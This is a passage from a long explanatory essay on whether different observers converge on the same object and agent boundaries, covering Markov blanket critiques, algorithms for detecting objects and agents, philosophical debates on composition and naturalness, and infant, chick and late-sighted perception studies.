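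Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, reply that this is no surprise when particles are tightly packed and interact mostly at short range. The result also depends on how many particles one labels internal, and on counting electrochemical influences while ignoring the simulation's Newtonian forces. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets" (named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl), which are properties of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical edges in the world. They argue that the mathematics of the first doesn't establish the second, and that much of the free-energy literature moves from one to the other without defending the extra assumptions.

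Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show that the boundary depends on what the modeller includes. A hammer striking below the knee makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the brain can make the same neurons fire. If a modeller treats the brain's command as the internal state, its Markov blanket contains the spinal neurons and also the hammer, which puts the doctor's hammer in the patient's boundary. The hammer is included because, once an observer knows that the neurons fired, learning that no hammer struck makes a command from the brain more likely. A physician objected that the brain's command isn't part of the true reflex, and that a model without it gives a sensible boundary. But he also thought that a fuller model, with hormones and salt levels, would bring the strange boundaries back.

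Another of the 35 published commentaries argues that nobody should have expected a single boundary. Cells, brain regions, people and nations can all count as agents, some of them inside others, so we have to say which kind we mean before asking where an agent ends. On this view, the extra assumptions are a legitimate part of the question. This defence of blankets is reasonable, but it implies that two observers will draw the same ones only if they are interested in the same kinds of agent. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) objects instead that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so a stable blanket can't be a feature of an organism.

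### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find blankets that move and exchange matter with their surroundings. They agree that blankets are far too common to define objects, and they add a second principle, Occam's razor. Among the possible divisions, their algorithm favours the one that gives the simplest account of how the whole system changes. It works as follows:

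1. The input is a series of measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 points along a burning fuse.
2. At every moment, each element has a label: environment, boundary or interior. Labels can change, but an element can't go from interior to environment without first being part of the boundary.
3. A few hidden variables summarize each of the three groups. Each measurement depends only on the variables for its own group, and the environment and interior affect each other only through the boundary.
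4. The algorithm estimates the labels from the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, then updates the rules that connect them, and repeats.
5. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity.

They tested it on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method with fixed blankets always labelled the middle ball as the object, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the still balls as the environment. Balls became the boundary only briefly, as they collided. The new algorithm also found a second solution, in which the still balls were the boundary, the balls swinging on one side were the object, and those swinging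 on the other side were the environment.

On the fuse, the best-scoring runs labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, even though the flame was always burning new material. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object. The third system was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose state loops around one centre and then another. The algorithm labelled the state "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between.

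The last system was a cell-like cluster of particles in a version of Lenia. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: an initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm therefore treated the membrane as a new object when its shape changed. An observer who wanted to follow one cell through its life would have to join these objects together.

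The flame is a success because the algorithm found a moving boundary without being told where it was. This also puts Wentworth's reply to Demski into practice, since the boundary is defined by the role that elements play rather than by their location. The evidence for convergence is weaker, because one of the researchers' aims was for the divisions to match human intuition, and they judged the results by how sensible they looked. None of the four systems clearly pursues a goal. The equations also treat inside and outside symmetrically, so the labels "object" and "environment" could be swapped in the Lorenz example without losing anything. An algorithm like this might find a person's outline, but it would need something more to distinguish a person from a flame.

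### Changing the world and seeing what adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for that difference by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start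 choosing left.

Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, the mouse will also change its choice. But if finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect of finding it, so the cheese is the goal. If the mouse's choice stops affecting anything, the mouse no longer adapts even to the cheese, which identifies the choice as a decision made for its effects.

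To do this in general, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a second variable that describes how it depends on its causes. For the mouse's position, the second variable is the slipperiness of the ice. For each ordered pair of variables, the algorithm changes the first, holds every variable outside the pair fixed, and records whether the second responds. The mouse example has six variables, and so thirty ordered pairs. The algorithm then uses further tests of the kind described above to identify the decisions and goals, and groups connected ones into agents.

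The result is provably correct under five assumptions. Two are especially demanding: that agents respond optimally to every change, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Both are easier to satisfy in a software simulation than in the real world.

Some of the resulting agents are surprising. An installed thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater started cooling the room. But the thermostat together with its design process is one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Similarly, an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, is usually an agent only together with its training process, because the finished system no longer adapts while the training process does.

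The number of agents the algorithm finds can also depend on which variables the model includes. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward for each. If the model includes variables for both components, the algorithm finds two agents, an actor that aims for high predictions from the critic and a critic that aims for accurate predictions. A simpler model of the same system contains only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

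The walker with a stick raises the same problem. If the model includes the hand's movements, the tip of the stick just follows them. If it leaves the hand out, the tip's movement adapts to the position of the kerb, and the algorithm would label that movement a decision. Whether the stick is part of the agent therefore depends on which variables the model includes. In either case the algorithm returns a diagram of decisions and goals, and someone still has to work out which physical surface, if any, corresponds to it.

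### What the methods need in advance

Critch's measures require the most input, since someone must supply the whole division, a set of possible histories and a family of decision rules. Beck and Ramstead's method needs measurements of elements that it can follow through time, a maximum number of objects and a limit on the number of hidden variables. Kenton and colleagues' method needs a list of variables, a way to set each variable and a way for any agent to learn about the change.

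One could try to combine the last two methods by using dynamic blankets to find the objects and then intervening to see which ones adapt. This would remove some of the guesswork, because the variables would come from the data. But dynamic blankets have two common solutions for Newton's cradle, and each would give the second method a different list of variables. Kenton and colleagues' theorem implies that two observers who started from the same list and ran the same ideal experiments would agree about the agents, but it doesn't imply that they would start from the same list.

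## Does the world itself contain privileged objects?

Metaphysicians disagree about whether the world comes already divided into objects. If it does, careful observers could all start from the same objects, so differences between observers' starting lists would matter much less.

### When several things make one

The philosopher van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, gave the dispute its usual form, which he called the special composition question. The question is what you would have to do to some non-overlapping objects, such as bricks, to make them compose something. They compose something if there is a further thing that has all of them as parts and has no part lying wholly outside them.

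Van Inwagen denies that bringing two things into contact is enough to make them one object. When two people shake hands, he says, no four-legged object comes into existence and then vanishes when they let go. He thinks a firmer connection makes no difference. There would still be only two people if paralysis locked their fingers together, or if one of them had strong glue on a palm. Even a surgeon who joined identical twins at the wrist, so well that nobody could find the seam, would not have made a third being out of them. Van Inwagen admits that he can't prove this from more plausible premises. But if he is right, an observer can't tell whether two things form one object just by measuring how firmly they hold together, and this applies to a hand and a stick as much as to two hands.

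Philosophers mainly defend four answers to the question of when objects compose something: always, never, only when they form a living thing, or roughly when common sense says they do. A standard test case is the trout-turkey, which would consist of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, each still attached to the rest of its animal.

| Do these compose one thing? | Always | Never | Only in a life | Common sense |
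|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atoms of a living trout | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The atoms of a cup | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Half a trout and half a turkey | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two people shaking hands | Yes | No | No | No |
| A walker and a stick | Yes | No | No | Probably not |

**Universalism** says that any objects, however unrelated, always make up a further object. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts "all the gerrymandered wholes" among the things that exist. The best argument for universalism concerns vagueness and is discussed below. The most obvious objection is that it implies there are trout-turkeys, objects made of part of a trout and part of a turkey. Universalists usually reply that people who deny this are talking only about ordinary things, much as someone who looks in the fridge and says there's no beer is talking only about the fridge. The Stanford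 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) records a good objection to this reply. If you ask the person at the fridge whether there is no beer anywhere in the world, they will explain that they didn't mean that. People who deny that anything has both fins and feathers don't seem to qualify their claim in the same way.

Van Inwagen has a different objection. He assumes that all the atoms that composed him ten years ago have since left his body. If atoms compose something however they are arranged, it would be arbitrary to say they compose different things at different times, so those atoms must still compose him. But by now they probably form a thin shell around the Earth, about eight thousand miles across, and he is not a shell. The argument depends on a person being wholly present at each moment. A universalist can instead hold that people extend through time and have earlier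 and later parts, just as they have left and right ones. The man and what those atoms compose would then be two objects extended through time that coincided for a while.

Nihilism holds that particles never compose a larger object, so there are particles arranged like a trout but no trout. The best argument for it is economy. If the particles arranged like a baseball are enough to explain why a window broke, the explanation doesn't need a baseball as well. Nihilism also removes old puzzles, such as how a clay statue can be the same thing as the clay when flattening destroys only the statue. The main objection is that people seem to exist and to have parts, and van Inwagen rejects nihilism for that reason.

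**Only in a life.** Skowronski's *Cryptobiosis and Composition* quotes van Inwagen's own answer from a 1990 book: things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view, van Inwagen exists, the four-legged object does not, and an organism can replace its atoms. But there are also no cups, stones or sticks. Hard cases include the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that can dry out until its chemistry almost stops and revive when wet. Of the four answers, this is the closest to a theory of agent boundaries, since it singles out bacteria and people. But it leaves out robots and nations, and it includes plants, which nobody would call agents without some argument.

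**On one view, things make up an object roughly when common sense says they do.** *The Naive Conception of Material Objects* (Korman 2007) defends the view that there are stones, statues, cats and cats' tails, but nothing that consists of Korman's nose and the Eiffel Tower. The best argument for this view is that nearly everyone believes it, and Korman thinks rival theories can't explain why such reasonable people would be so persistently wrong. It is hard to find a principle behind these common-sense judgments. For instance, being scattered can't be what rules out a trout-turkey (the front half of a trout plus the back half of a turkey), because the solar system is also scattered and common sense counts it as an object.

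### The argument from vagueness

Lewis and Sider argue that common sense and van Inwagen's answer both require a sharp cutoff where none can exist. The example is a hammer being assembled, whose head and handle start at opposite ends of a room and end up firmly joined.

1. If some collections compose something and others do not, there could be a series of cases that runs from one kind to the other, with only a tiny difference between neighbours. The moments of the hammer's assembly are such a series.
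2. The series must contain either a sharp cut-off or some borderline cases.
3. It can't contain a sharp cut-off, because moving the head a fraction of a millimetre is too small a change to explain why a new object exists.
4. It can't contain borderline cases either. If the head and handle compose a hammer, there are three things, and if they don't, there are two. In a borderline case, there would be no fact about how many things exist.
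5. So either every collection composes something or none does.

To reach "always", one must also reject "never", for example on the ground that people have parts.

The fourth step is the most disputed. There are borderline cases of baldness, and nobody concludes that everyone is bald or that no one is. Lewis's explanation, as *Composition and Vagueness* summarizes it, is that all vagueness comes from language. "Bald" is vague because people have never decided exactly how little hair it requires. But the claim "there are exactly two concrete things" can be expressed using only "there is", "and", "not", "all" and "the same as", plus a word for concrete things. Sider (2003) argues in *Against Vague Existence* that such words leave nothing undecided.

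One way to resist is to say that "there is" can be vague after all, though it is hard to explain how. Korman argues instead that a sentence can lack a definite truth value even when none of its words is vague. Another reply applies to a variant of van Inwagen's view, on which only conscious beings have parts. If consciousness is either present or absent, with nothing in between, then there is a sharp cut-off and consciousness explains it. That would help a rule about protecting people, but the premise about consciousness is at least as controversial as the conclusion.

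### Many things, few natural ones

The proposal about boundaries requires only that some divisions be better than others, which can be true even if the objects picked out by the worse divisions also exist. Lewis accepted that every gerrymandered whole exists, but he also thought that a small minority of properties are "natural", meaning that things which share these properties really resemble one another and that the properties help explain what those things cause.

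Lewis's distinction begins with properties because they are even more plentiful than objects. For him, any class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties, whether they are duplicates or have nothing obvious in common. Naturalness comes in degrees, with the properties of fundamental physics, such as charge, near the top. Green is fairly natural. "Grue", which in one version applies to green things first examined before 2000 and to blue things not examined before then, is much less so.

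Lewis extended the idea to objects by comparing a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped region of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Both exist, but density and chemical composition change abruptly only at Bruce's edge. Bruce is also much more of a centre of causes and effects. The trout-turkey does badly by the same standard, because part of its boundary cuts through the middle of a trout, with more trout on the other side.

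This kind of privilege also avoids the argument from vagueness. A hammer head halfway onto its handle can form a moderately natural object with it, and pushing it a little further can make that object slightly more natural, without making it unclear how many things exist. But this kind of privilege doesn't settle the case of the walker, because density and chemistry change abruptly at the skin, the coat and the stick.

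*Natural Objects* (2016) develops the comparison into a scale. The perfectly natural objects are those without parts. Roughly, a collection composes an object of a given degree of naturalness when its members are arranged in a way that appears in natural laws of that degree. On this scale, atoms are very natural, tables are highly non-natural, and arbitrary collections are perfectly non-natural. A person would presumably rank below the atoms in their body, so a rule that protected the most natural objects would protect the wrong ones. A rule about people has to specify which level it concerns, and naturalness alone doesn't determine that.

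### What words refer to

Lewis also used naturalness to explain how words and thoughts can be about one thing rather than another. He started from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that if a theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it, there are countless ways to assign those things to the theory's words that make all its sentences true. Adding a sentence to specify which assignment is right doesn't help, because that sentence also needs interpreting.

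Lewis replied that some of the constraint comes from the world. On his view, natural things and properties are more "eligible" to be meant, so when two interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, the more natural one is correct. Philosophers now call this reference magnetism. Lewis gives the example of a person who does sums but has never met a number above some large bound. Everything the person has done fits both addition and "quaddition", which matches addition up to that bound and gives 5 beyond it. Lewis holds that the person means addition, because it is the more natural operation and nothing they have said or thought favours quaddition. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) finds implausible commitments in Lewis's own version and considers alternatives.

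If reference magnetism is correct, a rule against crossing a person's boundary could have a definite meaning even if the people who wrote it never thought about trout-turkeys. But reference magnetism is a theory about how to interpret observers, and Lewis explicitly denied that it was a psychological discovery about what they tend to think. If we credit an alien with the concept of a cat because cats are eligible, we have assumed convergence in that case and can't also count it as evidence of convergence. The evidence has to come from cases where the two interpretations predict different behaviour, such as what the alien does when Bruce and the region behind him separate.

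### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a kind of privilege that is easier to connect with learning. On Dennett's account, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Simple rules fix each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, listing every cell's state takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only one glider, an observer who knows what gliders look like needs about 17 bits, 13 for its position and 4 for its orientation and stage. The observer can then predict where it will go. If there are two gliders,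 and the observer treats the front half of one and the back half of the other as a single thing, describing that thing takes about 35 bits. That is enough to describe both gliders completely, so this glider equivalent of a trout-turkey saves nothing.

Dennett's test resembles Wentworth's criterion of summary length, and it doesn't require objects to be fundamental. This is an advantage if, as *A flexible, sloppy blob?* (Ross 2023) argues, the basic laws of physics no longer refer to objects. Those laws describe fields, and particles are excitations of the fields and lack the individuality philosophers traditionally expected of objects. Ross and the philosopher James Ladyman still accept that stones and tables exist, as real patterns in roughly Dennett's sense.

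But the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett allows that one observer may use a simple pattern with many exceptions while another uses a more detailed pattern with fewer. Both may predict well, and there may be no fact about which is right. Requiring patterns to be real therefore rules out most of the absurd divisions, but it doesn't guarantee that two observers will choose the same one of the rest.

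### Would we believe in trees anyway?

Korman's *Objects* uses the example of a "trog", an object made of a dog and a tree trunk. People who see a dog beside a tree believe in the dog and the tree but not in the trog. According to the debunking argument, this is because evolution disposed humans to see connected, similar-looking things as units, and because communities pass on conventions for counting them. Neither explanation depends on which particles really compose something. If those facts had been different, people would have had the same beliefs, so it would be a coincidence if the beliefs were true. Korman quotes Sider as saying it would be "nothing short of a miracle" if reality happened to match our concepts.

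If this is right, agreement among people about trees is almost as weak a piece of evidence as agreement between two copies of one neural network. Developmental psychology studies how much of the tendency to see such units is inborn, but philosophers who make the argument have seldom examined the evidence from that field.

Korman's reply relies on two assumptions that he says most philosophers already accept: the kinds of things people interact with partly determine which concepts they have, and people are intelligent enough to understand their own concepts. If there are dogs and no trogs, a believer in common sense can then explain why people living among dogs acquired the concept of a dog and apply it correctly, without appealing to an extraordinary stroke of luck. The reply does little to persuade someone who is unsure whether there are trogs, because on the universalist view people interact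 with trogs too, every time they pat a dog standing next to a tree. But Korman says he aims to show that the common-sense view has less serious problems than its critics suppose, and the reply achieves that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out other ways to avoid the coincidence. Perhaps God arranged for our experiences to be accurate, or perhaps we have a capacity for rational insight into composition. Perhaps our beliefs determine which objects there are, but then observers with different beliefs would live among different objects and would not converge. Universalists have the simplest reply. If every collection composes something, we don't need luck to be right that trees exist. But universalists still have to explain why people notice trees and ignore trogs.

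Naturalness and real patterns make that easier to explain. Facts about composition may play no part in evolution, but sudden changes in density do, and so does the fact that a dog's legs move with its head. An animal that hunted the region trailing behind Bruce would starve. The debunking argument is therefore much weaker against the claim that our boundaries follow real patterns than against the claim that they mark out everything that exists. It still leaves open whether we notice the best patterns or only those that matter to primates of our size that rely heavily on sight.

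More human observers couldn't settle whether we single out dogs and trees only because of primate biology and human custom. That would take an observer that has to predict the same surroundings but has different senses, no human language or labels, and a separate evolutionary history or none. An octopus comes closer than a monkey, since its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago, though it too has to catch solid prey of roughly human scale. If such an observer tracked dogs and trees, primate biology and human custom would no longer be enough to explain why we do. If it instead tracked trogs, each composed of a dog and a tree trunk, and predicted the same events as well as we do with equally short descriptions, our preference for dogs and trees would be merely a convergence among humans. Neither result would decide between universalism and nihilism, because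 universalists and nihilists expect the particles to behave the same way.

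## Do infants and other animals start with the same objects and agents?

Human infants share their ancestry and senses with adults, so studying them can't decisively show whether different kinds of observers converge on the same boundaries. But infants haven't yet learned the words for things, and newborns have seen very little. If they divide a scene as adults do, language and custom can't be the reason. Newly hatched chicks allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can control everything a chick has seen. Experiments suggest that both infants and chicks perceive some boundaries before most learning, especially those of moving objects. The evidence about agents is harder to interpret and less informative about where an agent ends.

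The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed the best-known theory of what infants start with. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she argues that people have at least six systems of "core knowledge", which work automatically from birth onward. Two of them correspond to object boundaries and agent boundaries. On this account, infants expect an object to hold together as it moves, to follow an unbroken path, to be solid, and to affect other objects only by touching them. They expect an agent to move itself, perceive its surroundings and pursue goals efficiently.

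### A rod behind a block

Infants can't say what they see, so most of these experiments measure how long they look. An experimenter shows the same display repeatedly until the infant looks only about half as long as at first, a process called habituation. The infant then sees two new displays. Infants usually look longer at whichever one seems more different from the original display, so their looking shows how they understood it.

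Kellman and Spelke used this method with infants about four months old in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). In the main experiment, a 53-centimetre rod slid from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. The experimenters then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen the partly hidden rod as one object should have found the two pieces new.

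Kellman and Spelke repeated the experiment with other displays. The table gives the average increase in looking time from the last showing of the original display to the first showing of each test display, with 16 infants in each row.

| Original display | Increase for the connected version | Increase for the version with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 s | 32.2 s |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 s | 4.6 s |
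| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Block moving in front of a still rod | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Rod above and irregular red shape below, moving together | 5.4 s | 19.6 s |

When the rod moved behind the block, infants treated the connected rod as familiar and the broken one as new. A comparison group, who had watched the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, showed no preference. When nothing moved, infants looked equally at both versions, although the visible parts matched in colour and lined up. In another experiment, they noticed when the visible parts of the still rod changed, so they weren't ignoring it. They seem to have had no definite impression of what the block was hiding.

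In the last row, the visible parts differed in colour, texture and shape, and their edges didn't line up, but infants still saw them as one object because they moved together. For half the infants in the first row, the experimenters had used two separate pieces of rod. Those infants were wrong about the rod but had applied a sensible rule, since things rarely move together without touching.

Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, found a similar difference between infants and adults for objects in full view. Colour, texture and simplicity of form strongly influenced where adults saw one object end and the next begin, but they had no such effect on three-month-olds. By six or seven months, though, infants see some partly hidden objects as complete even when the objects are still, and aligned edges help even younger infants see moving objects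 as complete.

### How many things are there?

A rule based on movement sometimes gives fewer objects than an adult would count. In *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu, Carey and Welch (1999) showed infants a toy duck sitting on a toy car. Ten-month-olds didn't divide the pair into two objects until they had seen the duck move separately from the car. Twelve-month-olds could tell the toys apart by their appearance. A ten-month-old might likewise fail to separate a person walking from the coat they are wearing, because the coat rarely moves on its own.

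The same limit seems to affect objects seen at different times. Spelke describes an experiment in which a duck and a shoe appeared in turn from behind a screen, one on each side. When the screen came down, ten-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object than two, even though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. Infants did expect two objects when there were two screens and nothing had crossed the visible gap between them, so they seem to have counted objects by their paths through space rather than by their kind.

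Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, argue that the task was at fault because it requires infants to remember a sequence of events and compare it with a quite different scene after the screen has gone. In a simpler test, a box went behind a screen and a ball came out of the other side. Infants younger than ten months looked longer if the screen was too narrow to hide both, so they could use appearance to tell that there were two objects, at least when the task demanded less memory.

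Infants also start with only part of the physics of moving objects. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, compared two expectations about a ball that rolls out of sight. Infants of six and ten months expected it to follow a connected, unobstructed path, as four-month-olds had in earlier experiments. But four- and six-month-olds did not seem to expect it to keep going in a straight line. Inertia is as real as continuity, so truth alone doesn't explain why infants start with one and not the other. Continuity is perhaps more useful for deciding whether the ball that emerges is the one that disappeared.

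### Newborns

If infants are born with this concept of an object, newborns should pass the same test as four-month-olds. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, tried to make the test as easy as possible. They used a narrower block, placed the rod well behind it, and put dots on the background that disappeared and reappeared as the rod passed. The 16 newborns, who were 42 hours old on average, did the opposite of four-month-olds. Thirteen looked longer at the complete rod, which received 66 percent of the total looking time. They seem to have seen the partly hidden rod as two short rods that ended at the block's edges.

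Johnson and Náñez (1995) found that two-month-olds looked equally long at a complete rod and a broken one after seeing a computer display of the rod and block. In another experiment with a smaller block, two-month-olds looked longer at the broken rod, as four-month-olds do.

Slater and colleagues offer several explanations. Infants may need to learn about hidden surfaces by watching objects, or they may be born with the ability to perceive them but unable to use it until their visual system can detect that two things are moving together. Newborns may also connect parts only across very small gaps, but this is hard to test because their eyesight is so poor that they might not see a smaller block.

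Spelke points to a later experiment in which newborns did perceive a complete rod, but only when it moved in rapid jumps, as if under a strobe light. She thinks this kind of movement engages the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old part of the brain that works before the visual cortex is mature. If she is right, newborns have the ability but can rarely use it. The two results together could also be evidence that the ordinary ability develops through experience from a much narrower one.

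### Chicks with a controlled past

Chicks can see well and walk soon after hatching, and they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, which is called imprinting. An experimenter can raise a chick with one object, then offer it a choice of two and see which it approaches. Slater and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara imprinted chicks on a partly covered triangle. On the third day, the chicks consistently preferred a complete triangle to a fragmented one. This suggests that they perceived the partly covered triangle as complete, which human newborns usually fail to do with partly covered objects.

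In *One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks* (2021), Justin Wood and Samantha Wood more fully controlled what chicks saw. They raised each chick in a chamber with video screens for walls and showed it a single virtual object. The chicks could then recognize that object against backgrounds they had never seen. They must have separated the object from its first background, because a chick that had stored the whole scene as one picture would have had trouble when the background changed.

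In *Object Permanence in Newborn Chicks Is Robust Against Opposing Evidence* (2024), Wood and colleagues tested whether contrary experience could remove an expectation about objects. They raised some chicks in a virtual world where no object ever went behind another, and these chicks still searched for a hidden object in the right place. Other chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind a different one, as if it had teleported. These chicks saw thousands of such events and no normal ones. When tested, they still looked for the object where it had gone out of sight, as chicks raised with ordinary objects did.

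This is strong evidence that the expectation is inborn, but it is awkward for the claim that learners find good boundaries by fitting the world around them. In the teleporting world, an observer would have predicted events better by expecting objects to jump. The chicks agreed with ordinary observers because they failed to learn from what they saw. (Whether artificial neural networks trained on the same views behave like the chicks is a separate question, discussed later.)

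Nonhuman mammals also have expectations about how objects affect one another. In a 2021 experiment on "contact causality", Christoph Völter and Ludwig Huber tracked the eyes of pet dogs watching animated balls. In one version, a ball rolled into a second ball, which then moved. In the other, the first ball stopped short and the second moved anyway. The dogs' pupils were larger in the version without contact, and the dogs then looked longer at the first ball. The result concerns objects, although a ball that moves without being touched could also look like an agent. Pet dogs have seen many balls, so they may have learned this expectation rather than been born with it.

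### People who first see late

People who are born blind and gain sight years later know from touch that the world contains solid objects, but they have had little or no practice at finding them by eye. Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness*, studied three such people in India, aged 7, 13 and 29. All three could identify a simple shape on its own, but when two outlined shapes overlapped, they tended to count the overlap as another shape. In photographs, they divided objects into patches wherever the colour or brightness changed.

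When the parts of a shape moved together, all three people could immediately pick it out from overlapping shapes that had previously confused them. They were also better at recognizing pictures of things that often move, such as animals and vehicles. Months later, they had become much better at dividing still images into objects, which suggests that seeing objects move had helped them learn what the edges of still ones look like.

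Movement comes first, then colour and alignment, as in infants. A 29-year-old's brain is not still maturing as an infant's is, so general immaturity can't fully explain why still images are hard at first. Ordinary children also take years to become good at finding still shapes. *The development of contour processing* (Taylor, Hipp and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which people look for an outline made of short line segments among many scattered ones. Five- and six-year-olds tolerate less clutter than teenagers, who tolerate slightly less than adults.

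The study shows that common motion can link an existing concept of an object to an unfamiliar sense without much training. It can't show that someone without that concept would acquire it from vision, because the participants had handled objects and talked about them all their lives. Three people are also a small sample, and blurred vision may have made still images harder for them.

### What infants make of a reaching hand

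Finding an agent requires more than finding something that moves as a unit. Most research on this question uses a method that Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. Infants repeatedly watch a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The experimenter then swaps the toys, and the person reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy, now in the old place. An infant who saw only a moving arm should be more surprised when the arm takes a new path, while one who saw a person trying to get the bear should be more surprised when the person reaches for the ball.

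Woodward found that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, but not when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toys. A later study, *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, replicated the result with an agent that moved along a path to one of two goals. Infants looked for an average of 9.6 seconds when it took the old path to a new goal and 7.3 seconds when it took a new path to the old goal. Nineteen of the 24 infants showed this pattern. But where the infants looked in anticipation of the agent's action did not match their looking times. Infants can apparently notice a change of goal after it happens without using the goal to predict what the agent will do.

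Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, usually fail Woodward's test. One explanation is that infants learn about other people's goals by pursuing their own. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) suggests instead that three-month-olds understand that a reach has a goal but don't know whether the goal is an object or a place. In the usual demonstration, the person reaches for a bear that is always on the left, so the goal could be either the bear or that location.

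Their first experiment confirmed the failure. The 20 infants looked for 22.00 seconds when the person changed toys and 22.02 seconds when the person changed places. In later experiments, the person reached either for one toy wherever it was or for one place whatever was there. The infants then looked longer when that particular person's goal changed. They showed no such expectation when the arm moved passively.

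These experiments show that infants distinguish actions from mere movements, but they reveal very little about where infants place the agent's boundary. An infant who expects someone to reach for the bear could be attributing the goal to the hand, the arm or the whole person. The most relevant result comes from experiments with "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro so that three-month-olds can pick up toys by touching them. Woo and colleagues report that infants who had used the mittens passed Woodward's test only if the person they were watching wore one too. The mitten seems to have been part of what made the reach an action for these infants, who hadn't simply learned that hands pursue objects.

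### Movement as a sign of life

Other experiments test what makes an infant treat something as an agent. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, infants saw a pair of objects, such as a toy dog and a toy truck, and then watched an indistinct shape move behind a translucent screen. The infants linked the way the shape moved with a kind of object. They looked longer when the test suggested that the truck had been moving if the shape had changed speed and direction, and when it suggested the dog if the shape had moved like an inanimate thing.

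Chicks also respond to signs that something moves itself. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) showed newly hatched chicks an animation in which one shape moved by itself and set another in motion by hitting it. The chicks later preferred to approach the shape that had moved itself. They had never seen a living thing move, so this is some of the clearest evidence for an inborn response to agents.

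The inborn category is broad. According to Spelke, human newborns are equally interested in the movements of a person and a hen, and in a direct gaze from a person, a monkey and a sheep. Spelke also thinks infants have one system for agents, who act on objects, and another for social beings, who share attention and feelings. Younger infants appear to see any given movement as either an action on an object or a social one, even though the people they know best do both all day. If so, the adult concept of a person combines two categories that infants at first keep separate.

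Infants can also treat the same object as an agent in one situation but not in another. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds watched a mechanical claw either help a puppet open a box or slam the box shut. They attributed a goal to the claw only if it had slammed the box shut, even though its physical boundary was the same in both cases. Adults also tend to see agency behind harmful events, so more experience doesn't necessarily remove this bias.

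### What looking times can show

In a famous experiment, infants watched a hinged screen rotate with a block behind it. The screen either stopped at the block or appeared to pass straight through it. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, and the original researchers concluded that they knew the hidden block was still there. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) objected that infants may look longer at an event without being surprised by it, because they prefer what is new, what is familiar, or what has more going on.

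Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to different versions of the event, including the impossible one, and then showed all the infants every version. They concluded that preferences for novel and familiar displays could explain how long the infants looked, without assuming that the infants had any belief about the block.

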